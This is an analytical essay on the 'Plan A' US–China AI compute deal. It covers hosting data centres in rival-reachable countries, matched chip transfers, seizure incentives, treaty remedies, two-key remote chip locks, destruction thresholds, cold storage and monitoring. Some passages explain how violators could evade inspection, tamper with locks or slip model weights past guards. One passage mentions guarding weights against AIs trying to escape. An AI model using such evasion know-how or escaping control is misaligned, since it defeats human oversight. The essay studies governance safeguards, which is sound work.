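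Davidson's rule still has gaps. Long-range missiles could threaten the troops sent to take a data centre, and a ban on nearby bases would not remove that threat. An owner could also pass soldiers off as security contractors, so the agreement would have to limit the number of staff and the weapons they carry, and let the rival's inspectors check both. Russia could reach the Mongolian sites as easily as China could, and under the rule the US would have nobody there to stop it.

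The host country's police could control the outer fence while the owner's civilian staff ran the building and inspectors from the rival watched the gate. This could work in Mongolia if the police had orders not to resist a lawful Chinese entry. Beijing would be less comfortable with Canadian police, since Canada is an American ally. It might ask for guards from a state outside the alliance, who could at least report whether the Americans had a reason to come in.

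### What the hosts can demand

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". He argues that host governments would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees. When the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that Canadians might protest, Kokotajlo answered that the parties could pick a different country. He expects many countries to volunteer, because hosting would bring power as well as money. Mongolia might ask to see what happens inside the data centres or to own a share of them. It could also destroy them, since they would be on its territory.

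Recent deals in the Gulf suggest that some countries would volunteer to host the data centres. In May 2025 the US and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and its partners planned the first gigawatt. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, describes Project Halo, a 2-gigawatt project that the start-up Luma plans to build in Saudi Arabia by 2028 or 2029. It would use at least as much power as all of Mongolia's plants can generate. Clark sees such projects as a sign that countries want "to buy their way into relevance" in AI.

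The Gulf states, led by the Emirates in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking, offered capital, energy and fast construction, and in return obtained chips that Washington had been reluctant to sell them. Washington had leverage too, because it could withhold export licences, and it did not approve large sales to the leading Emirati and Saudi companies until November 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes an earlier American rule, since abandoned, that would have made the largest US cloud companies keep at least half of their installed compute at home and pressed the new AI hubs to limit Chinese equipment. An administration with that outlook would not readily put its newest data centres on China's border.

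These deals are poor evidence that a host would accept Plan A's military terms. The Gulf governments wanted data centres partly to draw the US closer, and they could expect American help protecting them. But a host under Plan A must agree to leave the buildings almost undefended and perhaps to let a foreign army in. The strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026 will also have reminded other governments that such buildings can be targets.

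A host country can ask for more once the data centres are built, because the owner has spent billions on a site that it can't easily move. Before construction, Mongolia would have to compete with other candidates. Mongolia has won concessions on a completed investment before. After a long dispute over the Oyu Tolgoi copper mine, the mining company Rio Tinto and its partner agreed in 2022 to write off about $2.4 billion of the government's debt to the project. A data-centre treaty could fix taxes and power prices in advance, but the host would still have leverage because it would know that both great powers depended on its cooperation.

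The rival can also put pressure on the host country. China buys most of Mongolia's exports. When the Dalai Lama visited Mongolia in 2016, China imposed new charges on Mongolian goods and postponed loan talks, and Mongolia's government soon said it would not invite him again. China could use similar pressure to have Mongolia delay permits or cut power to American data centres, without invoking the agreement. The US, which buys most of Canada's exports, could put the same pressure on Canada over Chinese data centres there. A country close enough to the rival to suit Plan A will often depend on trade with it, so the agreement would need to treat pressure on a host as a violation.

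### Moving first

Even if the hosts agree and the sites have power, each side has a reason to wait for the other to move its chips first. In the invented example, A and B each plan to place 4 million of their 10 million H100-equivalents within the other's reach. If A moves all 4 million while B waits, B can destroy or seize them, and A has none of B's within reach to retaliate against.

The parties can reduce this risk by moving chips in matched batches. Each batch could be 400,000 H100-equivalents, and the two sides could take turns going first.

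| Move | A's chips within B's reach | B's chips within A's reach | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves a batch | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| B matches it | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| B moves a second batch | 400,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| A matches it | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |

After twenty moves, ten by each side, both have 4 million chips abroad, and the difference between the numbers they have at risk has never exceeded 400,000. If B betrays A at the worst moment by destroying the unmatched batch, B has 10 million chips left and A has 9.6 million. Smaller batches would narrow the gap, but inspectors have to count each batch and confirm that it is running before the next one leaves. At a month per move, the process takes twenty months.

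The threat is weak during those months. After the first pair of moves, each side can destroy only 4 per cent of the other's chips, which may not deter a government that expects to gain a lot by cheating. The parties would need another safeguard in the meantime, such as keeping chips awaiting relocation switched off under the rival's seal.

Real fleets are also unequal. By the earlier count, the US had 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had 2 million. If each moved 1 million and lost them, the US would keep 93 per cent of its chips and China only half. China would probably prefer equal shares, with each side moving half its chips, or 7.2 million American and 1 million Chinese. If both sides then destroyed the chips they could reach, the American lead would stay at about seven to one. But if both seized those chips in working order, each would end up with 8.2 million.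 Washington could accept equal shares only if it was confident that seized chips would not work.

Matching new construction instead of existing chips would ease this problem, because both sides would start with nothing abroad. The slower host would then limit how fast both sides could build. If Mongolia could connect half a gigawatt of new supply a year, it could power about 750,000 more H100-equivalents each year at present efficiency, so reaching 4 million would take more than five years. China could fill its Canadian sites much sooner, but under matched batches it would have to wait for Mongolia's power stations.

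## What a state gains by seizing a data centre

Moving chips in matched batches keeps the two sides about equally exposed, but it doesn't determine how much a chip is worth to the state that seizes it. Plan A relies on the owner's staff to ruin the chips before they are seized. If the staff fail, a state could gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it.

### Who could take a site, and how

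Suppose an American data centre stands in Mongolia. The Mongolian government could seize it for itself, or China could seize it without asking Mongolia. Mongolia could also seize it on China's behalf, because China has paid or pressured it to, or because the agreement obliges it to help.

Mongolia could seize a data centre on its territory by law or by force, since it has a parliament and police. China would need a right of entry under the agreement, help from Mongolia, or its own troops. In Canada, the US could probably leave the seizure to Canadian police acting under Canadian law.

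A seized data centre is worth more to a state that has a company able to use the chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* raises the possibility that Gulf hosts would try to seize American chips if AI became important enough to them. Under the reported terms for the Abu Dhabi campus, the Emirati company G42 would receive a fifth of up to 500,000 chips a year, and American companies would receive the rest. If the Emirates took everything, G42 would have five times as many chips. Mongolia has no comparable company, so it would mainly gain a data centre to rent out or hold for ransom.

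Seizing a data centre by force can also ruin what the state wants from it. When Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, the fire-suppression systems added water damage to the structural damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A takeover by law leaves the power, cooling and often the staff in place.

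Governments have several legal ways to take over foreign property. Expropriation transfers ownership to the state. Requisition lets the state use the property, usually for as long as an emergency lasts. Sanctions typically freeze the property, so the owner keeps the title but can't use or sell it. A host can also get much of what it wants without taking over the property. Brookings points out that governments may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

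Canada has strong powers to seize property. Its Emergencies Act lets the federal government appropriate and use property in an international emergency. Since 2022 its sanctions law has let the government ask a court for ownership of frozen assets, but this is slow. In June 2023 Canada ordered the seizure of a Russian Antonov cargo aircraft that had stood at Toronto's airport since February 2022, and it did not apply to a court for ownership until 2025. Sanctions could close a Chinese data centre within a day, but Canada would need its emergency powers to start using the chips soon afterwards.

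### What an investment treaty offers the owner

Most investment treaties forbid a host state from expropriating a foreign investor's property without prompt and adequate compensation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's client note *AI Data Center Buildout* cites a UN count of at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. The treaties may also cover indirect measures, such as arbitrarily revoking a permit and leaving the owner with a worthless building. The owner can bring its claim before an international tribunal instead of the host's courts.

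An American owner in Mongolia could rely on a treaty in force since 1997, and a Chinese owner in Canada on one from 2014. Both treaties contain exceptions for a state's essential security interests, and a host that closed a data centre to prevent an AI race would surely invoke them. Quinn Emanuel thinks a proportionate security measure that applies to everyone is easier to defend than one that excludes foreign operators, but a seizure under Plan A would single out one country's operators.

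If China seized the data centre, the American owner would have little recourse against China. The treaty binds Mongolia, and the US and China have no investment treaty. The owner could argue that Mongolia had failed to protect the site, but Mongolia could hardly pay. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a million H100s would cost $31 billion, which is more than Mongolia's economy produces in a year.

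The usual remedy for a seizure is money, but investment cases commonly take three to five years, and collecting can take longer. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos filed claims in 2005 and won $50 billion in 2014. Russia still hadn't paid when the Dutch Supreme Court rejected its last appeal in 2025.

By the earlier arithmetic, a year's worth of AI progress might take two weeks in 2033, so a four-year case would last about a hundred times as long as the race that the seizure affected. The award would also reflect the market price of the chips, since no tribunal could value a lead in AI, and the company couldn't use the money to buy back a lead it had lost.

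Compensation could work against Plan A. A company that expects to recover its data centre, or to be paid for it, has a reason to leave the chips intact, because destroying them could weaken its claim. Mongolia would also hesitate to help China enforce the agreement if it might owe American companies billions for doing so. The agreement would need to waive compensation claims for authorised seizures but preserve them for all other seizures.

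### Embassy status

Some commentators on the Gulf deals proposed "data embassies", in which American law would govern data stored in a foreign data centre. An article in Just Security mentions the idea, but it was unclear at the time whether US officials had adopted it. Estonia made such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 so that it could keep backups of government records in a building that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission.

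Full embassy status would defeat the purpose of exposing a site. The Vienna Convention of 1961 bars the host's agents from entering an embassy without the consent of its head, and makes the premises immune from search and requisition. The host must protect the premises even after diplomatic relations end or war begins. An American data centre with this status would be off limits to Mongolian police when Plan A depends on someone being able to enter.

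A narrower status could be useful, in which the agreement permanently protected customers' data but protected the building from the host only until the rival formally declared a violation. Mongolia could then not seize the site over a tax dispute, but China could still enter to enforce the limit. This rule would help only against governments that were reluctant to break it. In 1979, for example, Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran with their government's support, and it took the US 444 days to get its people back.

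### Three takeovers

Nexperia, a Netherlands-based maker of basic chips for cars and electronics, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions under a 1952 law meant to secure goods in an emergency. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) reports that the order barred significant changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, operations and staff for a year, because the government feared a transfer to China. In October a Dutch court suspended the Chinese chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under independent management. Court papers showed that American officials had earlier told the Dutch that he would probably have to go for Nexperia to escape US export restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but the case shows how hard it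 can be to tell whether a host is acting for itself or for a rival.

China retaliated in less than a week by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers soon had trouble getting parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025 and China eased its restrictions, but the court did not give Wingtech its shares back.

The Dutch side controlled only part of a working company. Nexperia's Chinese units stopped taking instructions from headquarters in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026), and have since been arranging Chinese suppliers of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. The owner, Wingtech, also lost heavily. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 90 per cent lower than a year earlier, and its auditor could not verify 57 per cent of its assets.

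More than a year after the intervention, the two sides are still fighting over the company in court. A court in Dongguan has frozen Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million, and that Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China. The court-appointed managers are now looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech calls the managers' conduct an expropriation, although the Dutch state never took ownership.

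Russia gained more when it took over the Russian power stations of the Finnish energy company Fortum. In April 2023 President Putin put them under the "temporary management" of a state agency, in a decree that described the move as a response to Western measures against Russian property. A new chief executive took over almost immediately, and the plants kept running. Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion and began arbitration in 2024.

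Aircraft are a closer match to chips, because they are complex machines that depend on a foreign maker for parts and support. When sanctions in early 2022 required leasing companies to end their Russian contracts, Russia let its airlines re-register and keep more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft, worth about $10 billion. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts, but the airlines kept many of the aircraft flying for years by taking parts from others and importing more through other countries. The leasing companies claimed against their insurers, and several won their main case in London only in June 2025.

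None of these owners destroyed the property before losing it, but they were companies in commercial or political disputes and had reason to hope for a settlement. Operators who believed that the chips would give an enemy superintelligence might act differently. But a takeover can begin with a court order and a new manager, and staff who see only that may not realise in time that they are supposed to destroy the data centre.

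### What would still work

A data centre is more self-contained than Nexperia. The centre's chips can keep running the models already loaded on them as long as they have electricity, cooling and any permission the hardware requires.

The scale of chip smuggling suggests that China can use American chips without the maker's cooperation. In March 2026, US authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer over the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to ForkLog's *US Uncovers $2.5 Billion AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026). Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much for chips they couldn't run. American engineers have much less experience with Huawei's chips, so the US might take longer to start using a Chinese data centre it seized in Canada.

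Some chips are easier to carry off than others. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 is small enough to smuggle, while the WSE-3, a far larger chip from the American company Cerebras, is much harder to steal. Racks that hold 72 chips weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling. A state that seized these racks and wanted to use them quickly would run them where they stood, so it would need to hold the site and its power supply.

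A lack of spare parts would only gradually slow a state that seized a data centre. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, the loss would come to about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a state with no replacements would still have about 75 per cent of its chips after three years. Missing software updates would matter on a similar timescale, since the installed software would keep working, so neither shortage would stop a race that lasted weeks.

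The site would also contain model weights, the numbers that a trained AI system consists of. In Alexander's account of Plan A, outgoing data links are so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage drives. These measures protect the weights from hackers and from AIs trying to escape, but not from a state that controls the building. The weights may be the most valuable secret left, because Plan A publishes training methods but bans new open releases of advanced models. The owner can protect the weights more easily than the chips. If the site stores them only in encrypted form, staff can erase the key in seconds and cut the power to clear the chips' memory.

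A host that took over a data centre by law could try to keep its technicians, as Fortum's plants kept their workforce when the management changed. American technicians in Mongolia would probably leave if Chinese troops arrived, and China would have to bring its own. The replacements would need time, perhaps days or weeks, to learn the layout and get past the passwords. If the chips are intact, this delay may be the owner's best protection.

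### The gain if captured chips work

In a footnote to his critique for Forethought, Davidson gives Plan A's division of the world's compute in 2040 as 35 per cent for the US, 20 per cent for China and 45 per cent for everyone else. The table assumes that all American and Chinese compute is within the rival's reach, and it leaves out other countries and cold storage.

| Event | US share | China's share |
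|---|---|---|
| Nobody seizes anything | 35 | 20 |
| China alone seizes working chips | 0 | 55 |
| The US alone seizes working chips | 55 | 0 |
| Both seize working chips | 20 | 35 |
| China alone seizes, captured chips stop | 0 | 20 |
| Both seize, captured chips stop | 0 | 0 |

If captured chips keep working, China gains even when the US retaliates in full. The two countries swap holdings, so China ends up with 35 instead of 20, which is 75 per cent more than under the agreement. Retaliation can't deter China if China would welcome the exchange. The US would lose 15 points and would have reason to fear that China might start the exchange.

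The result changes if the owners destroy some of their chips. Let *f* be the fraction of captured chips that still work, and *p* the chance that the US takes China's sites in return. If China strikes, it can expect to hold 20 × (1 − *p*) + 35 × *f*, which is more than 20 if *f* is greater than 0.57 × *p*. China therefore gains compute only if more than 57 per cent of the captured chips survive when retaliation is certain, or more than 29 per cent when the chance of retaliation is one half.

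For the US, the same calculation gives 35 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *f*, which exceeds 35 only if *f* is greater than 1.75 × *p*. If retaliation is certain, the US can't gain compute by striking first, even if every Chinese chip survives. If the chance of retaliation is one half, 88 per cent of the chips would have to survive. The side with less compute therefore has a much stronger incentive to strike first.

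These thresholds measure only how much compute a state holds. In a race, its lead over its rival matters more, which makes cold storage important. Davidson puts the cold-storage shares at the pre-deal levels of 80 per cent for the US, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for others. If total compute has grown ten-thousandfold by 2040, all the chips in cold storage make up 0.01 per cent of the total, and America's make up 0.008 per cent. If both sides lost their exposed data centres but China captured 1 per cent of the American chips intact, it would gain 0.35 per cent of the total, about 44 times what America holds in cold storage.

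The operators would have to destroy all but about one chip in 4,400 to keep what China captures smaller than America's reserve. In 2033, after only hundredfold growth, one in 44 could survive, assuming the same shares. These numbers depend on uncertain growth estimates, and the US might capture some Chinese chips too. Still, the longer Plan A lasts, the larger the share of their own chips the operators would have to destroy for its collapse to be safe.

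### Who must give permission

Accounts of Plan A differ on who would control the remote lock on each chip, which determines whether a state would gain by seizing a data centre. Davidson describes American chips that need "continue" messages from China to keep running. The 80,000 Hours summary likewise describes "kill switches controlled by the rival". But Kokotajlo told Lawfare in an August 2026 interview that both governments would have access to the switches and that "either one of them" could shut down the new data centres.

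If American chips need only China's permission to run, China can stop them, but it can also seize them and keep granting permission, so the lock doesn't make them less valuable to seize. If they need only US permission, whoever seizes them can't run them, but China loses its means of enforcement. If they need permission from both, China can stop them by withholding its permission, and the US can do the same as soon as Chinese troops enter the building. Mongolia couldn't use them alone either. Kokotajlo described this last version, and a compute agreement that relies on seizure needs it.

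Each permission must also expire quickly. By the earlier estimate, a year's worth of AI progress might take about 14 hours in 2040 if all the compute were used for it. A state that seized chips with a day left on their permission could get a lot done before the chips stopped working. The owner's half of the lock would have to resist tampering, because the state's engineers could open the chips.

An owner that cheats may weaken its own protection against seizure. Davidson worries that a violator would secretly disable the locks on its chips so that the rival couldn't turn the chips off. If it disabled the locks completely, the chips would also run for anyone who captured them.

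A state gains no compute by seizing chips that won't work for it, but it still has other reasons to seize them. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan suggests that China might deliberately trigger mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Davidson's figures suggest that China would lose ground in AI itself, however, because falling back on cold storage would leave it with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half.

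Unlike destroyed chips, locked chips also keep their value to the owner, because both governments could agree to restart them. A government could therefore seize the exposed data centres, which Friedman calls "valuable economic hostages", and bargain with them over tariffs or Taiwan without running a computation on them.

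## Switching off or destroying a data centre

The lock that makes a captured chip useless is also the mildest way to punish a violation. A government could use it to shut down a data centre remotely, and could restart the data centre if the dispute were settled. If the lock failed, the government would have to destroy the chips or the building.

### How a continue message works

The obvious design is a switch that turns a chip off when a signal arrives, but a cheating owner could simply keep the signal from reaching the chip. Petrie (2025), who has published a detailed design for an off-switch, therefore relies on the principle of a dead man's switch, like the pedal that a train driver must keep pressed. The chip runs only while permission keeps arriving. Adapted to two governments, his design would work like this:

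1. The manufacturer builds a public key for each government into the chip. The key can confirm that a message came from that government, but nobody can use it to forge one.
2. The chip generates a random number, and the data centre sends it to both governments.
3. Each government that has no objection signs the number with its own secret key and returns it. This is the continue message.
4. The chip checks the signatures, and checks that the number is the one it just generated, so the owner can't reuse an old message.
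5. The chip tops up an allowance of running time, which falls as it works. If the allowance reaches zero before new messages arrive, the chip stops computing.

Petrie's design scatters thousands of small security blocks among the chip's computing circuits, because a single security circuit would be a single point of failure. Each block makes its own check and holds up the data passing through it if permission has lapsed. This doesn't damage the chip, which restarts when new messages arrive.

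The parties would have to choose the length of the allowance, because a violator can keep working until it runs out. The table shows how much progress a violator could make in that time, measured at the 2030 pace and using the earlier estimates of how much an intelligence explosion would speed up progress.

| Allowance | Progress in 2030 | Progress in 2033 (25 times faster) | Progress in 2040 (625 times faster) |
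|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 25 hours | 26 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 25 days | 1.7 years |
| 1 week | 1 week | 6 months | 12 years |

An allowance of a week might be short enough at first, but by 2040 even a day would be too long. Ordinary servers can handle hourly messages for 20 million chips, which come to about 5,600 a second. But with an hourly allowance, a two-hour cable fault would stop every data centre that depended on the cable. The agreement would need several independent routes for the messages and a rule for telling a breakdown from a punishment.

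### Which side can stop a chip

Under Plan A, either government could halt a chip. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, and Kokotajlo both describe the rule this way. Some summaries mention only the rival's control, probably because that is what enforces the limit. The scenario's passage introducing MACD, which hardlyworking1 quotes, relies on seizure and self-destruction and doesn't mention a lock.

The drafting must specify that the chip needs both governments' signatures to run. If either signature were enough, the chip would stop only when both governments withheld theirs, so a violator could keep its own chips running.

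### What exists and what would have to be fitted

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would need an "operating license" to run, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Like Petrie's design, it is still a proposal. Companies can already buy other kinds of kill switch, such as one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials AI agents need. It helps a company control its own software but wouldn't stop a government that owned the machines.

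Chip makers have also had commercial reasons to avoid such locks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Plan A would require Nvidia to build a kill switch and Huawei to build one that Washington could use.

Petrie's blocks are part of the silicon, so nobody could add them to a finished chip. A new AI chip typically takes two or three years to go from design to mass production. Existing chips would need something cruder, such as a change to the software that starts them or a separate device in the server, which the owner could remove more easily. Alexander's estimate of one or two years is for monitoring equipment, and he doesn't estimate how long fitting locks would take. He concedes in a footnote that the locks may not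 be ready when the deal begins, and suggests using cruder kill switches until they are.

Installing the devices might not take long. If each server holds eight of the 20 million chips and a technician needs an hour per server, 1,250 technicians could finish in a year. Agreeing on a device that both governments trust, and then making 2.5 million of them, would probably take longer.

A delay matters because compute grows so quickly under Plan A. In the AI Futures Project's supplement, as Davidson cites it for Forethought, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. If built-in locks arrived two years late, the stock would have grown about 25-fold before they were in place. An intelligence explosion on those chips would run more than nine times faster than one before the deal. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* places MACD in the scenario's section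 on 2034. If MACD took effect only then, it would come after the steepest growth.

An owner that keeps a chip for years could probably tamper with any lock, given enough skill and money. Putting thousands of blocks on each chip is meant to make this slow and expensive. Inspectors could also examine chips at random, provided they can recognise an altered one. If the owner had altered 1 per cent of the chips at a site, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95 per cent of the time. If it had altered 0.1 per cent, the figure would fall to 26 per cent. Even if the examination ruined all 300 chips, the cost would be about $9 million at 2025 prices, which is small compared with the cost of a large site. Inspectors could also hold drills, withholding messages from a few racks to see whether they stop, but a successful drill would prove only that the lock worked that day.

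### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

Governments that doubt the lock would want a physical alternative. The best observed case of physical damage to large data centres is Iran's attack on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, which followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran. On 1 March 2026 Amazon reported that "objects" had hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department had shut off power to the building and its generators, and Amazon was waiting for permission to turn the power back on, according to the company's notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

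The next day Amazon confirmed that the objects were drones. They had directly struck two facilities in the Emirates, and another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes caused structural and water damage and disrupted the power supply, according to the company's notice in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

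The strikes disrupted or degraded dozens of cloud services, according to TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists banking and payments among the activities affected. Amazon divides each region into zones, separate groups of buildings, so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. After the first strike, Amazon said the other zones in the Emirates were still working, according to *Amazon reports drone strikes on AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). But customers reported trouble in two zones there, and a service designed to survive the loss of one zone may fail if it loses two.

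Amazon initially expected to need several hours to reconnect the first zone. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by 3 March the company was warning of a "prolonged" recovery. Later that day Amazon described progress in the Emirates, but its notices from early March gave no date for a full recovery. Services were still disrupted on 11 March, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* reports that the war disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month.

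A ten-day outage would be significant under Plan A, because it would cover most of an intelligence explosion in 2033 if the explosion lasted two weeks. The firefighters took a building offline by cutting its power, using local authority and no weapons. Mongolian or Canadian officials could do the same, though the chips could run again once the power returned.

The case is weaker evidence that an attack could permanently eliminate a large AI site. Amazon was trying to restore its buildings, and it didn't report in its notices how many servers it lost. The sites served banks and government offices, and a large AI campus may be laid out differently, with many separate halls and its own power plant. Damage to one hall could interrupt a training run that used the whole campus, but the operators could restart it in the surviving halls. Iran was also fighting a war, so it didn't have to spare the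 staff or prove that it had destroyed a particular share of the chips.

### How much would have to be destroyed

Plan A requires much more than an outage, because it aims to return each side to the compute it had before the deal. The next table sets that level to 1 and excludes cold storage. It assumes, as before, that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster.

| Share of compute destroyed | Compute left in 2033 | Speed in 2033 | Compute left in 2040 | Speed in 2040 |
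|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 | 10,000 | 625 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

Destroying 90 per cent of the compute would be a catastrophe for the owner, but in 2040 the surviving 10 per cent would still allow an intelligence explosion 125 times faster than one in 2030. If China had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each American site, 5 per cent of the compute would survive on average. In 2033, that would be five times the pre-deal stock.

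This is a good reason to have both the lock and the physical threat, as Kokotajlo wants. If each fails 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, only 0.25 per cent of the compute survives. In 2033 that would equal a quarter of the pre-deal stock, but in 2040 it would equal 25 times that stock. But the failures may not be independent, because a state planning a violation would work on defeating the lock and defending the buildings at the same time.

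### Models and algorithms that survive

A violator could keep its model weights and research findings even if its chips were destroyed. Davidson expects it to copy them out of the data centre continually from the start of a secret project, so even a fast strike would miss the earlier copies. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Plan A's slow data links and searches at the door are meant to keep such copies from leaving, but guards employed by the violator would let the drive through, so the rival's inspectors would have to search people themselves.

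The copied model would still need chips to run on. One of the plan's writers, commenting on Mowshowitz's introduction, estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. He gave such a project roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected by 2040. A project that received a stolen model that capable would start at that level. In the scenario's default case, without a deal, AI goes from there to superintelligence in two months. The fivefold rule gives a rough estimate of nearly two years for the same step with a thirtieth of the compute, far less than the decade or more that the plan relies on.

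Published research would survive too. Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and regulators then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Davidson points out that a violator could start using all the banned techniques almost immediately. If the deal collapsed, everyone could use them. If the techniques let each chip do ten times as much useful work, a state left with its pre-deal chips would have the equivalent of ten times its pre-deal compute.

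### Fabs and robots

Surviving fabs could soon replace the lost chips. If the stock of chips grows from 20 to 100 times its pre-deal level in 2032, the fabs would make 80 times the pre-deal stock that year, a rate that could replace the entire pre-deal stock in under five days. By 2040, even at the slower growth that the AI Futures Project assumes for the later 2030s, this would take two to three hours. The new chips would need buildings and electricity, but a state with many construction robots might be able to provide both quickly.

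Plan A puts fabs and robots, as well as data centres, within the rival's reach. Davidson argues that a country punishing a violation could not spare the robots, because billions of them could quickly build new fabs. He concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

The plan's own forecasts suggest that the loss would be very large. The AI Futures Project expects world output to grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. If destruction took output back to where it started, 99.5 per cent of it would disappear. Most people would have no wages, since only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37. The rest would depend heavily on a citizen's dividend, which Alexander describes as pegged to compute. They could not simply return to the old economy, because its workers and factories would have been idle or converted for years. These forecasts may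 be far too high. Slower growth would make the loss smaller, but it would also weaken the case for destroying the robots, because they could not rebuild so fast.

A government could spare the fabs and robots to limit the damage, but then the effect on compute might last only days. For a lasting effect, it would have to hit plants further up the supply chain. The most advanced fabs need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the chipmaker TSMC has its main fabs in Taiwan. A strike on American and Chinese zones would leave both companies' home plants intact, and the Dutch and Taiwanese governments have not agreed to let them be destroyed.

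One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed dismantling the supply chain at the start of a deal instead, including the lithography machines and the equipment that makes them. He guessed that rebuilding it and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Investors would lose heavily, but the economy would not yet depend on AI for most of its output. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried, however, that a covert project with 100,000 chips, too small to matter much among many data centres, could gain a real advantage if there were no others.

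### Cold storage

After this destruction, each side would turn to the chips it keeps in cold storage. These chips can't depend on the rival's continue messages, because then the rival could stop them too. Inspectors would therefore have to check seals and power lines to confirm that the chips were off.

The cold-storage reserve preserves the unequal shares of compute from before the deal, while Plan A lets China catch up in active compute. The table below uses Davidson's figures for 2040 to show the effect of destroying everything except cold storage. The first row gives shares of the world's active compute, and the second gives shares of its cold storage, which is a far smaller total.

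| | US | China | American lead in compute | American lead in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before destruction | 35% | 20% | 1.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| After destruction | 80% | 8% | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Destruction would therefore worsen China's relative position. China could match a year of American progress in about 18 months beforehand, but would need five years afterwards. Beijing would have to weigh this before punishing a violation. Hidden chips would change little, since the American lead would still be about 8.5 to 1 if China had secretly kept another 1.4 per cent of the world's pre-deal compute. China's gains in algorithms and chip-making would help it more, because they would survive the destruction.

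The parties could choose different reserves. To keep its lead at 1.75 to 1 after destruction, the US could cut its cold storage from 80 to 14 while China kept its 8. The US would then give up most of its insurance, and the advantage it had before the deal, to make the threat fairer to China. It could instead keep its 80 and allow China a larger reserve, but China would need almost 46, nearly six times its pre-deal level.

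Both reserves would be small compared with the computing power other countries held. In Davidson's figures for 2040, the rest of the world has 45 per cent of active compute, about 5,600 times America's cold storage. If the US and China destroyed only each other's data centres, another country or group of countries would be far ahead in AI, so the arrangement would have to cover data centres elsewhere too. Davidson imagines placing some of Europe's within reach of the US and some within reach of China, but each power would then have to trust the other to destroy the ones within its reach.

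The agreement would also have to specify how ready for use the stored chips may be. A state could restart them within days if they were kept installed and wired, but chips kept in crates would first need buildings, cooling and power. The American stock of 2025 alone would draw 9.6 gigawatts. A race on pre-deal compute might last about a year, so a few months' delay in restarting could decide the outcome.

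## Monitoring what the chips are used for

A government can punish a violation only after noticing it, so its monitors have to detect it within the breakout time, which shrinks as the stock of chips grows.

### How much time a rival has

Researchers call existing chips that nobody is yet using to their full, dangerous potential a "compute overhang". Under Plan A the overhang grows every year. A violator could switch the chips it already has to forbidden work overnight, without buying or building anything. Davidson, in his critique for Forethought, compares these chips to dry tinder. Mowshowitz reports that another critic, Curt Tigges, shares this worry.

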